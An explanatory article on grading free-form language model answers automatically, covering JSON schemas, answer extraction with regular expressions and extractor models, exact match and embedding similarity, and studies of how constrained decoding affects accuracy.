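# Scoring free-form language model answers automatically: JSON schemas, exact match and BERTScore

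## How a free-form answer becomes a score

Researchers measure what large language models can do by asking them questions and grading the answers. Some questions are multiple choice, so grading means checking whether the model picked the right letter. Others ask for a free-form answer, which the model writes itself. Free-form answers are closer to what people want from a model in ordinary use, but they are much harder to grade by computer. Evaluators usually grade them by comparing each one with a *reference answer*, which they have accepted as correct in advance. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?" the reference answer is "Canberra".

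Free-form answers are hard to score because many different strings can be correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading in terms of sets. If *Q* is the question, *R* the model's response and *A* the set of all correct answers to *Q*, grading means deciding whether *R* belongs to *A*. If *A* has only one member, a program can compare *R* with it. For most questions in ordinary language, *A* contains too many paraphrases to list. The evaluator knows one member of *A*, the reference answer, and needs a rule for recognizing the others.

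Any such rule can produce a *false accept*, where it marks a wrong answer as correct, or a *false reject*, where it marks a correct answer as wrong. For example, a program that only looks for the word "Canberra" will accept "Sydney, not Canberra", while one that requires the reply to be identical to the reference will reject "It's Canberra".

People are good at recognizing paraphrases, but they are slow. Chandak and colleagues graded models' answers to two sets of exam questions by hand. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, each grader needed about a minute per answer, with web search and a calculator. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 harder questions, grading four models' answers to one question took about five minutes. At a minute per answer, grading all 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would take one person about 200 hours per model.

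### An invented example

Norvane Tools is an invented company, and all the facts about it here are invented too. The question is: "How did Norvane Tools' revenue change in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the quarter before, and why?" As a sentence, the reference answer reads:

> Norvane Tools' revenue rose 4.0% in the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026, because it raised the price of its cordless drills.

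Suppose three models reply as follows.

- The reworded answer is correct: "Norvane Tools took in four percent more in Q2 2026 than in the quarter before. It had started charging more for its battery-powered drills."
- The reversed answer is wrong about the direction: "Norvane Tools' revenue fell 4.0% in the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026, because it raised the price of its cordless drills."
- The wrong-number answer has lost a decimal point: "Norvane Tools' revenue rose 40% in the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026, because it raised the price of its cordless drills."

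The reversed answer shares 22 of its 23 words with the reference. It is also plausible, since a price rise can drive customers away as well as bring in money. The reworded answer is the only correct one of the three, but it looks least like the reference.

To grade an answer piece by piece, an evaluator divides it into *fields*, which are named slots such as a date or a category. The usual container for fields is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format for data. A JSON object is a pair of curly brackets around a set of keys, each with a value. As Droettboom (2023), in *Understanding JSON Schema*, explains, the keys must be strings, meaning text in quotation marks, while a value can be a string, a number, true or false, null, a list or another object. Here is the reference answer in five fields:

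```json
{
  "company": "Norvane Tools",
  "direction": "increase",
  "change_percent": 4.0,
  "period_end": "2026-06-30",
  "reason": "It raised the price of its cordless drills."
}
```

The same facts could go into JSON in many other ways, with different keys or with the date as "June 30, 2026". A *JSON Schema* settles the matter. It is a machine-readable description of which fields an object must have and what type each value takes, and a program that the JSON Schema project calls a validator checks objects against it. A schema for the revenue question might be:

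```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "company": { "type": "string" },
    "direction": { "enum": ["increase", "decrease", "no change"] },
    "change_percent": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
    "period_end": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "reason": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["company", "direction", "change_percent",
               "period_end", "reason"],
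  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "enum" restricts a value to a fixed list, so "increase" passes but "up" fails. For "change_percent", 4 and 4.0 are the same value, but "4.0" in quotation marks is a string and fails. The schema sets a minimum of zero for this field so that only the "direction" field gives the sign. Otherwise, a model could write the same fall as either 4.0 or -4.0.

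Some defaults are looser than a newcomer would expect. Droettboom points out that "format" is normally just an annotation, so a validator accepts "last summer" as a date unless someone turns on format checking. Missing and extra fields are also allowed by default, which is why the schema above needs its last two entries.

### The steps from text to number

The first step is to obtain an answer. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an evaluation as a dataset of questions, a "solver" that produces the answers and a "scorer" that grades them. The instructions to the model can ask for ordinary prose, prose with a marked final line, or JSON. A model writes its reply one *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Developers who want JSON can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that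 would break the developer's schema, as OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains.

The next step is *extraction*, which means finding the answer inside the model's text and placing it in fields. Extraction should yield "Norvane Tools", "more", "four percent", "Q2 2026" and the sentence about battery-powered drills from the reworded answer. If the model replied in JSON, most of this work is already done.

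The extracted values then need *normalization*, which rewrites them into a common form. "More" becomes "increase", "four percent" becomes 4.0 and "Q2 2026" becomes 2026-06-30. That last conversion assumes that Norvane's financial year follows the calendar, which is not true of every company. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) puts text into lower case, removes articles and strips punctuation before counting shared words. These rules are reasonable for prose but dangerous for numbers, because a program that simply deletes punctuation turns both "4.0%" and "40%" into "40", and the wrong-number answer would then match the reference perfectly.

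The scorer then compares each value with the reference. The strictest method is exact match, which gives 1 if the two normalized values are identical and 0 otherwise. It suits the "direction" field, which has only three possible values, but it can reject correct answers in fields that allow different wordings. For example, one question in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues concerns the nationality of the film director Hal Ashby. The reference is "American", so a model that writes "United States" gets 0 for the field. Softer methods give partial credit for shared words, measure similarity of meaning, or use another language model to compare the values.

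Measuring similarity of meaning requires a way to turn words into numbers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text. One simple way to build an embedding for a word is to count how often every other word appears near it; current systems get theirs from neural networks. *Cosine similarity* then measures how far two embeddings, *u* and *v*, point in the same direction:

cosine(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

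The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths is necessary because vector length biases the dot product, as Singh (2024) notes in *Natural Language Processing*.

In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, "rose" is (3, 4), "climbed" is (6, 8), "drill" is (4, -3) and "fell" is (4, 3). The cosine of "rose" and "climbed" is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, even though one list is twice as long as the other. For "rose" and "drill" it is 0, and for "rose" and "fell" it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The example puts "rose" and "fell" close together because opposites like these tend to appear in the same surroundings ("revenue rose", "revenue fell"), and an embedding built from a word's surroundings will place them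 near each other. This affects BERTScore, a similarity score that uses embeddings to pair up the word pieces of two texts.

The last step is to combine the results, first across the fields of one answer and then across all the questions. The simplest rule is to take the mean. With exact match on every field, the three answers about Norvane score as follows.

| Field | Reference value | Reworded answer | Reversed answer | Wrong-number answer |
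|---|---|---|---|---|
| company | Norvane Tools | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| direction | increase | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| change_percent | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| period_end | 2026-06-30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| reason | It raised the price of its cordless drills. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correct but reworded answer therefore gets the same score, 0.8, as the two wrong ones. It loses its point to a false reject, because "charging more for its battery-powered drills" is not the same string as the reference. The other two lose theirs to real mistakes. A pass mark of 0.8 or below makes the two wrong answers false accepts, and any higher mark makes the correct answer a false reject. The problem is using one comparison for every field. A method that recognized the paraphrase in "reason" would raise the reworded answer to 1.0 and leave the other two at 0.8.

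### Whether the output parses, follows the schema and is true

A low score can also come from trouble with the format. When a model has to answer in JSON, the evaluator is really asking whether a program can parse the output (read it as JSON at all), whether the parsed object follows the schema, and whether its values are true. The answers can differ for one and the same output:

| Output for the Norvane question | Parses? | Follows the schema? | True? |
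|---|---|---|---|
| The reworded answer, as plain prose | no | no | yes |
| The reference object, with "4.0" in quotation marks | yes | no | yes |
| The reversed answer, as a well-formed object | yes | yes | no |

OpenAI and Google both warn that a model's output can follow a developer's schema and still contain wrong values. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the older "JSON mode" ensures only that the output parses, while the newer feature ensures that it also follows the schema, except in cases such as a refusal or a reply that hits the length limit. Google tells developers in its own *Structured outputs* to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". According to *ExtractBench* (2026), existing tests of structured output check whether it conforms to a schema but not whether the extracted values are correct.

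An answer can follow a schema without containing any of the requested data. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, describes a failure called schema echo, in which a small model returns something that mirrors the schema instead of filling it in. The schema for the Norvane question would reject an exact copy of itself, because the copy has none of the five required fields and several that aren't allowed. Without the "required" and "additionalProperties" entries, the copy would pass. It is an object, it has no "company" or "direction" field that could break a rule, and the defaults allow missing and extra fields.

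Evaluators also have to decide how to score an answer in the wrong format. Singh and colleagues set the score for every value to zero if the output does not parse or breaks the schema. That makes sense when the output feeds straight into a database, which cannot use a malformed record even if its contents are true. It makes less sense when the aim is to find out what a model knows, because a correct answer reworded in plain prose would score the same as an invented figure. UK AISI's *Scorers* explains that Inspect's scorers that look for an answer in a set pattern also give 0 to a reply without the pattern, just as they would to a wrong answer, but attach the reason "invalid_response_format" so that evaluators can count those cases separately. Singh and colleagues also separate format failures from wrong answers by reporting both the share of outputs that pass the schema and the share of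 values that are correct.

Truth is the hardest of the three to check, and a scorer that relies on a reference answer only checks whether the model agrees with that reference. A correct answer can disagree with the reference when a question has several correct answers that are not paraphrases of each other. For example, if exchange rates also helped Norvane's revenue, a model that gives them as the reason is right but disagrees with the reference. The reference can also be wrong. If Norvane corrects its accounts in September and the rise turns out to have been 3.6%, every model that gives the true figure will get a 0 for "change_percent" until someone updates the reference object.

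## Extracting the answer from ordinary text

When a model replies in prose, the evaluator has to extract the fields from the text. Searching for a fixed marker takes the least computation. If that fails, the evaluator can try looser patterns, ask the same model to restate its answer, or give the reply to a second model that fills in the schema. Any of these methods can lose a correct answer, and those that use a model can also turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

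### Searching for a marker

For a pattern search, the evaluator tells the model to end with a phrase such as "Final answer:". A program then looks for the phrase with a *regular expression*, a compact description of a pattern of characters. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, used this one:

```text
Final answer:\s*(.+)
```

The pattern matches the words "Final answer:", then any spaces or line breaks, then everything up to the end of the line. The program searches the whole reply and returns the text matched inside the brackets as a single string, or nothing if the marker is missing.

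Suppose the evaluator asked for the direction and size of the change after the marker, and the model behind the reworded answer about Norvane Tools replied:

```text
Norvane Tools took in four percent more in Q2 2026 than in the quarter
before. It had started charging more for its battery-powered drills.
```

**Final answer:** up four percent
```

Models often use double asterisks for bold text, so the pattern returns `** up four percent` and the program has to strip the asterisks. Normalization then turns "up" into "increase" and "four percent" into 4.0. The other three fields stay empty, even though the company, the quarter and the reason are in the text above the marker. With exact match the answer gets 0.4, half its score with all five fields filled in.

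Small differences in formatting can make extraction fail. If the model writes `**Final answer**: up four percent`, the asterisks before the colon prevent a pattern that expects `Final answer:` from matching. In mathematics, models often put the result inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and the command ends up in the extracted string. A reply that hits its length limit may also stop before it reaches the marker.

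Some replies contain the marker twice because the model corrected its answer. A reply might first give a fall of four percent, then identify that as the change from a year earlier and give a rise instead. A program that keeps the first match extracts the retracted answer. Keeping the last match solves this, but it fails when the reply answers the question and then discusses another quarter.

### Fallback patterns

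Many evaluators therefore try several patterns in order. The program looks for the marker first, then for a phrase like "the answer is", and finally for something as loose as the last number in the text. Looser patterns match more replies but are more likely to extract the wrong thing. For example, without its marked line, the reworded answer gives the size of the change only in words, so a program that falls back on the last number returns 2026.

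In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried such patterns one at a time on five *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro when the pattern required fixed wording such as "The answer is". It scored 66.8% when the program took the last standalone capital letter, 68.4% with a longer list of phrases, and 72.1% with the rules built into lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source evaluation tool.

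The patterns gave different results on one of Qwen3-32B's replies. The strictest pattern found nothing. The longer list of phrases matched an answer in the middle of the model's reasoning and missed the real one at the end, which contained typesetting commands. The last-capital rule returned "C", but that "C" was a unit of measurement in the text of an option. Only a pattern that matched a letter in brackets extracted the right answer. Questions that ask which option is *not* correct also cause problems, because a model working through them will write "B is correct" about an option it is about to rule out.

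An evaluator who tries several extraction rules in order should record which rule produced each answer. If one model's score depends mostly on answers extracted by the last rule, a person should read some of those replies before comparing the model with others.

### How much pattern matching loses

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the losses for 36 open-weight models (135 million to 70 billion parameters) on 15 tasks. Six were multiple choice, five were mathematics, and four required answering from a passage of text. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens and had to finish with "Final answer:".

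To determine which replies were correct, the researchers had Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5 compare each one with the reference answer. Eleven people labelled a random sample of 3,212 replies and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them. A third of the 80 disagreements were over replies that could reasonably be marked correct or incorrect. In the rest, the human label was wrong about as often as Nemotron's.

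The researchers then compared the pattern-based scores with these labels. They split the difference into parsing failures, where the pattern found no answer, and matching failures, where it found one but the comparison reached the wrong verdict. Some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model and type of task | Change in accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
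| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | -30.4 | -29.0 | -1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | -23.8 | -0.5 | -23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | -0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B, passages | -28.7 | 0.0 | -28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B, mathematics | -10.8 | -1.1 | -9.7 | up 0.4 |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, the pattern found no answer in 92.1% of replies from Llama-3 70B, compared with 18.5% for the much smaller Llama-3 8B. Gemma-3 4B rose six places in the multiple-choice ranking because other models lost points, while its own score barely changed.

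Separating extraction failures from matching failures makes extraction look better than it is. In one of the paper's examples, Falcon-3 7B solves a geometry problem and ends with "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a box. The extraction pattern captures the box along with the number, so the result doesn't match the reference answer, 45. The error is counted as a matching failure, even though a better extraction step would have avoided it.

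The losses on passages also need careful reading because the scorer was ROUGE-L, not exact match. ROUGE-L gives partial credit for words that appear in the same order in both texts. Many of the Gemma-3 answers followed the format but were too wordy to match the reference. Exact match would not have scored them higher, since it only credits answers identical to the reference, and ROUGE-L gives those full marks too.

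Because so many losses come after a successful parse, a fallback that runs only when the pattern finds nothing can't recover much. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with a small grading model they had trained, which a later section covers. On passages, the pattern alone agreed with the labels 73.0% of the time. Sending only the unparsed replies to the grader raised agreement to 75.2%, while sending every reply raised it to 89.2%.

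### When extraction errors change a comparison

Ramos, Alves and colleagues (2026) checked patterns against a human reader in *EuroLLM-22B*. Gisserot-Boukhlef and Boizard also worked on this paper, so it isn't fully independent evidence. The team asked three models 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, telling them to finish with "the answer is X". A person then marked all 1,200 replies. The team also scored the replies with a set of patterns and with a panel of three large language models, whose verdicts it averaged.

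On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 57% by pattern matching, 92.3% by the model panel and 92% by human marking. Across all the benchmarks, the panel's scores stayed within about two points of the human scores. Pattern matching was just as accurate for Gemma-3-27B on three of the four benchmarks, because Gemma kept closely to the requested format. On MMLU-Pro, pattern matching gave Gemma and Qwen-3-32B 59% each and Llama 56%. Human marking also gave Gemma 59%, but it gave Qwen 73% and Llama 66%, which moved Gemma from joint first to last.

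A little algebra explains when this happens. Let *r* be the share of all answers that are false rejects and *a* the share that are false accepts. Then

measured accuracy = true accuracy − *r* + *a*

Errors in two models' scores cancel out of the difference between them only if the errors are equal. On GSM8K, the patterns lowered Gemma's score by 11 points and Llama's by 35, which turned a true gap of one point into a gap of 25.

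Large errors can therefore leave a ranking almost intact. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, all nine Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models lost between 10 and 16 points on mathematics, yet each moved fewer than three places on average. The pattern could be good enough to rank those nine models, but not to determine whether a model gets 90% of problems right.

Parsing failures also do no harm when the missing answer was wrong anyway. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, the pattern failed to extract an answer from any of Llama-3 1B's replies, but only one of those replies was correct. The number of correct replies that went unparsed is therefore a better measure of the damage than the failure rate alone.

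All of these models are open-weight, and today's strongest models may follow formats more reliably. The same algebra still applies to them, so when two models score only a point or two apart, a small difference in how they format answers is enough to reverse their order.

### Asking the same model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues proposed a method called Answer Regeneration that needs far fewer rules. The evaluator switches off the model's reasoning mode and gives it the original question, its own full reply and the word "Answer:". For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator picks the option that the model now gives the highest probability. For an open question, the evaluator takes the short text that the model writes. Evaluators can also use a similar two-step process to keep format rules from interfering with the model's reasoning.

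On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all five models scored higher with restated answers than with the best pattern for each model. The gains ranged from 1.2 points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B to 5.0 for Qwen3-32B, which moved from second place to first. A higher score doesn't prove that the extraction was better, so the researchers read 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed and noted the answer that each chain of thought supported. The restated answers matched these notes far more often than the answers extracted by the pattern did.

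Restating the answer doesn't always give a higher score. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% with restated answers and 91.9% with a pattern. Among the GSM8K replies on which the two methods disagreed, the restated answer was correct in 16.3% and the pattern's answer in 6.1%, so neither was right in most of them. Restating also requires an extra call to the model for every question, and the restated answer can differ from one the model had already stated plainly.

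Truncated replies are harder to score. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU replies ended before the model had finished thinking, mostly because it got stuck repeating itself, and a pattern often finds no answer in them. Answer Regeneration produces one anyway, but the model may not have reached that answer in its original reply. In that case, the evaluator has given the model a little more time rather than extracted an answer it had already given. Truncated replies can explain at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points gained for Qwen3-32B, because only 2.8% of its replies were unfinished and the pattern already got over a third of those right.

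Using a different model for the second step changes what the score measures. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it restated its own answers, but 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may be better at reading a messy chain of thought. It also scores much higher on MMLU (83.3%), so it may have given some of its own answers instead of restating R1-Llama-8B's. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is right. Jo and colleagues found broadly similar results with different second models, but they still recommend using the model under test, because giving a final answer is part of what the test measures.

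### Filling the schema with a second model

The same worry applies when a second model fills in a whole schema. This model, the *extractor*, receives the reply, the schema and usually the question, and returns a JSON object. From the reply about Norvane it might produce:

```json
{
  "company": "Norvane Tools",
  "direction": "increase",
  "change_percent": 4.0,
  "period_end": "2026-06-30",
  "reason": "It had started charging more for its battery-powered drills."
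}
```

All five fields now have a value, and exact match gives 0.8, as it did when the extraction was perfect. A good extractor can handle bold text, numbers written as words and a missing marker, and it can usually identify which of two conflicting answers is the model's final one.

The extractor did more than copy, though, because it worked out the date from "Q2 2026" in the reply. The same ability lets it repair mistakes. In the wrong-number answer, it might change 40% to 4.0. If a reply breaks off at "because it raised the", it might add "price of its cordless drills". If a reply never mentions the period, it can take it from the question. Each of these repairs produces a false accept, and the final score then measures the two models together rather than the one under test.

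Some precautions make this less likely:

- The extractor should never see the reference answer.
- The schema should let it leave a field blank. The Norvane schema demands a value for every field, which pushes the extractor to invent one. Changing the type of "change_percent" from `"number"` to `["number", "null"]` gives it a way out, and the other fields need the same change.
- The extractor can return exact quotations, such as "four percent" and "Q2 2026", and leave the conversion to ordinary code. A program can then check that every quotation really occurs in the reply. An extractor that changes 40% to 4.0% will fail this check, but one that quotes a figure the model later withdrew will pass.

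Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) show in *LogicSkills* why it is useful to let an extractor leave an answer blank. After they trained a small Llama model on two kinds of logic exercise, its accuracy on a third kind, picking the conclusions that follow from some premises, fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Their extractor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could return "Indeterminate" when a reply gave no answer. The share of replies that gave an answer fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those replies barely changed. The drop in accuracy therefore came mostly from replies without a usable answer. If the extractor had guessed answers for those replies, the drop would have looked like a loss of logical ability.

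### Auditing the extractor

An evaluator can check an extractor by comparing a random sample of replies with the values extracted from them. The evaluator shouldn't see the reference answers, because the extracted value should match the reply even when the reply is wrong. Another check is to plant errors in correct replies, by changing a number or deleting the reason, and run the extractor again. If it returns the original number or the missing reason, it is correcting the replies instead of copying from them.

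Rabern and colleagues audited 100 extractions. GPT-4o compared each extracted answer with the raw reply and flagged five as possibly unfaithful. A person then reviewed those five and ten of the others. Of the five flagged, one was a clear error, in which the model had revised part of its answer halfway through and the extractor had kept the old version. Another was ambiguous. The other three came from replies that contradicted themselves, and the reviewer thought the extractor had made a reasonable choice. The researchers estimated from this audit that the extraction was 98–99% accurate.

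That figure depends heavily on GPT-4o's check of its own extractions. A model that misreads a reply when extracting the answer may well misread it again when checking, and a person reviewed only ten of the 95 cases it had passed. Finding no errors in ten random cases is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as about one in four.

In the ambiguous case, the extractor accurately copied a badly formed logical formula but did not repair it. The audit counted this as a possible failure because Rabern and colleagues wanted minor notation errors fixed before scoring. Leaving the formula unrepaired would be correct in an evaluation of whether models can write valid formulas, so evaluators need to decide before the audit starts which repairs they will allow.

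Checking extractions by hand also requires a large enough sample. If a person reads 150 randomly chosen extractions and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2%. At a minute each, that takes two and a half hours.

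## Asking the model for JSON directly

An evaluator can avoid most of this extraction work by having the model answer in JSON from the start. But the schema then becomes part of the test, because it limits the answers a model can give and can change how much the model reasons before answering. UK AISI's *Structured Output*, part of the Inspect documentation, warns of "unknown effects on model task performance" and advises evaluators to test a schema before relying on it.

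### Designing a schema for scoring

A good scoring schema leaves few ways to write the same correct answer. UK AISI's example asks for the RGB code of a color, which gives its amounts of red, green and blue. For white, a model might write "255,255,255", "rgb(255, 255, 255)" or a whole sentence. A schema with three integer fields, "red", "green" and "blue", removes these differences, so the scorer only has to compare three numbers.

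Each field should have the narrowest type that allows every correct answer. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a number for mathematics problems and a fixed list of four letters for multiple choice. For GSM8K, the description of the answer field adds "integer only", but validators ignore descriptions, so 12.5 would pass unless the type were "integer". A type that is too narrow is worse, because it excludes correct answers. If "change_percent" accepted only integers, a model that correctly put the rise at 3.6% would have to write 3 or 4.

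A field's name should include its unit. A field called "change" could hold 4.0 (a percentage), 0.04 (a fraction) or a sum in dollars, and whoever writes the normalization rule would have to guess the unit. The name "change_percent" specifies it before the model writes the number.

A fixed list of options needs to include one such as "unknown". The Norvane schema offers only "increase", "decrease" and "no change", so a model that can't determine what happened to the revenue still has to pick one. A random guess is right a third of the time. If a model can determine the direction for 60% of companies and guesses the rest, it will score about 73%, and its output won't show which correct answers were guesses.

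Instructions can make models guess systematically. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, instructs models that can't find the value of a required field to use the schema's default or, if there is none, the first option listed. In the Norvane schema, the first option is "increase", which is also the reference value. Any model following this rule would therefore get a point for the direction even if it failed to find it.

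Adding "unknown" to the list solves this if the scorer counts "unknown" separately from wrong answers. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system that extracts facts about battery experiments from dataset pages and papers, uses a special symbol for facts that the source doesn't state. Its evaluation can then distinguish a wrong value from a hallucination, which is a value given when the source has none. The option does little good if "unknown" and a wrong answer both score 0 and nothing else discourages guessing, because a guess might be right. In that case, the evaluator has to ask for "unknown" explicitly or score wrong answers lower than "unknown".

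For numbers and free text, null can play the same role, as it does in an extractor's schema. A field can be *nullable* and still required, so it must appear even when its value is null. *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that questions students about their essays, requires all eight fields in one of its schemas but lets the four that quote the essay be null, so the model can decline to quote. A missing field then always means a format error, and a null always means that the model gave no answer.

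A schema can't express some rules. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) has models read hospital discharge summaries, list the reasons for admission and name the dominant one, which must be on the model's own list. JSON Schema has no standard way to compare one value in an object with another, so ordinary code has to make that check afterwards.

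The order of the fields matters because models write from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't change it. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* puts a "thought" field before "answer" in its schemas for mathematics and multiple choice. However, validators accept an object's fields in any order, so the schema's order may be lost. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) used software that sorted the fields alphabetically, which puts "answer" before "reasoning", so it renamed them "1_reasoning" and "2_answer".

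With these changes, the Norvane schema becomes:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "working": { "type": "string" },
    "company": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "direction": { "enum": ["increase", "decrease", "no change",
                            "unknown"] },
    "change_percent": { "type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": 0 },
    "period_end": { "type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date" },
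    "reason": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
  },
  "required": ["working", "company", "direction", "change_percent",
               "period_end", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model can reason in the new "working" field, which the scorer ignores. The separate "reason" field is part of the answer and explains why the revenue changed. The minimum of zero applies only to numbers, so null still passes.

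### How constrained decoding works

A prompt can only ask for this structure, whereas constrained decoding enforces it as the model writes. Each token takes five steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A program works out, from the schema and the text so far, which tokens could come next in a valid object.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking).
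4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalizing).
5. The decoder picks a token from the new probabilities and adds it to the text.

Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, given the prompt and everything written so far, and let *A* be the set of tokens that could come next. The new probability *q*(*t*) is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

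where *Z* is the sum of *p* over all the tokens in *A*.

Suppose two models have just written `"direction": "` under the original schema, which has no "unknown" option. For simplicity, assume each possible value starts with a different token.

| Next token | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| increase | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
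| decrease | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| no (as in "no change") | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| unknown | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

For model A, *Z* is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50, so each surviving probability doubles. For model B, *Z* is 0.20, so each is multiplied by five. After masking, the two models behave identically, even though model A leaned towards a rise and model B put most of its probability on "unknown". If the list included "unknown", model B would output it 80% of the time and model A 17%.

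Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that masking also looks only one token ahead. Suppose a model would write "no data" with probability 0.7 and "increase" with probability 0.3. The mask allows the token "no" because it could begin "no change". Only "change" is allowed next, so the model reports "no change" 70% of the time, even though it would never have written that without the mask.

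### What enforcement leaves open

If the model finishes its reply, constrained decoding guarantees an object with the right fields and types, but the values can still be wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured form and correctness separately on function calls, in which a model names a program to run and supplies its inputs. Enforcing a schema raised the share of well-formed calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced well-formed calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%.

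Providers also support only part of JSON Schema. *ExtractBench* reports that Anthropic's service refused recursive schemas (ones that refer back to themselves) and schemas above a certain complexity, while Google warned that it might reject very large or deeply nested ones. So a schema that works with one provider may fail with another, which makes it hard to test their models under identical conditions. UK AISI adds that the "strict" setting, which is supposed to force a reply to follow the schema, doesn't work with some models, so the scorer still has to validate every reply.

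### Whether the request or the enforcement lowers accuracy

A model that has to write JSON might also reason less well. Tam, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. They compared answers in prose with answers in a requested format and with JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. JSON mode usually scored lowest on reasoning tasks, but on classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, it often did as well as prose or better.

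Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in all its JSON-mode replies, so the comparison with prose partly tested whether reasoning before answering helps. On GSM8K, the newer GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% in prose, and it did better with a full schema enforced (91.7%) than in the less strict JSON mode (87.0%).

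Lee and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models (3 to 32 billion parameters) competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each format was tested with and without constrained decoding, which makes 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 comparisons with the free answers.

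Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 comparisons and rose significantly in four. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the 72 losses, out of 48 comparisons. A language model judged the mathematics answers because a rule-based scorer had exaggerated the losses. On the science questions, only seven of 48 comparisons showed a significant change in either direction.

Most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt. With the full format instructions, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered them by a further 1.6. The researchers found a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect was present without enforcement.

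Enforcement mattered more for JSON on mathematics than in these averages, which cover all four formats. The six models lost an average of 6.6 points there when the prompt asked for JSON and about 11 when the decoder also enforced it, so the request still accounts for more than half of the loss.

Newer closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano all scored slightly higher on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON in the decoder did not hurt GPT-5.4-nano, but enforcing XML lowered its mathematics score by 59 points because the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

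Verma came to nearly the opposite conclusion about where the loss arises. That test used 200 GSM8K problems and five runs per condition, with the models' thinking mode off. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Prose | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models. Enforcing it then lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points, and Verma concluded that the decoder caused the drop, not the request. This conclusion rests heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, since Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points to enforcement and the 4.4-point loss for gpt-oss-20b comes from noisier data. Still, a 25-point drop is too large for evaluators to ignore.

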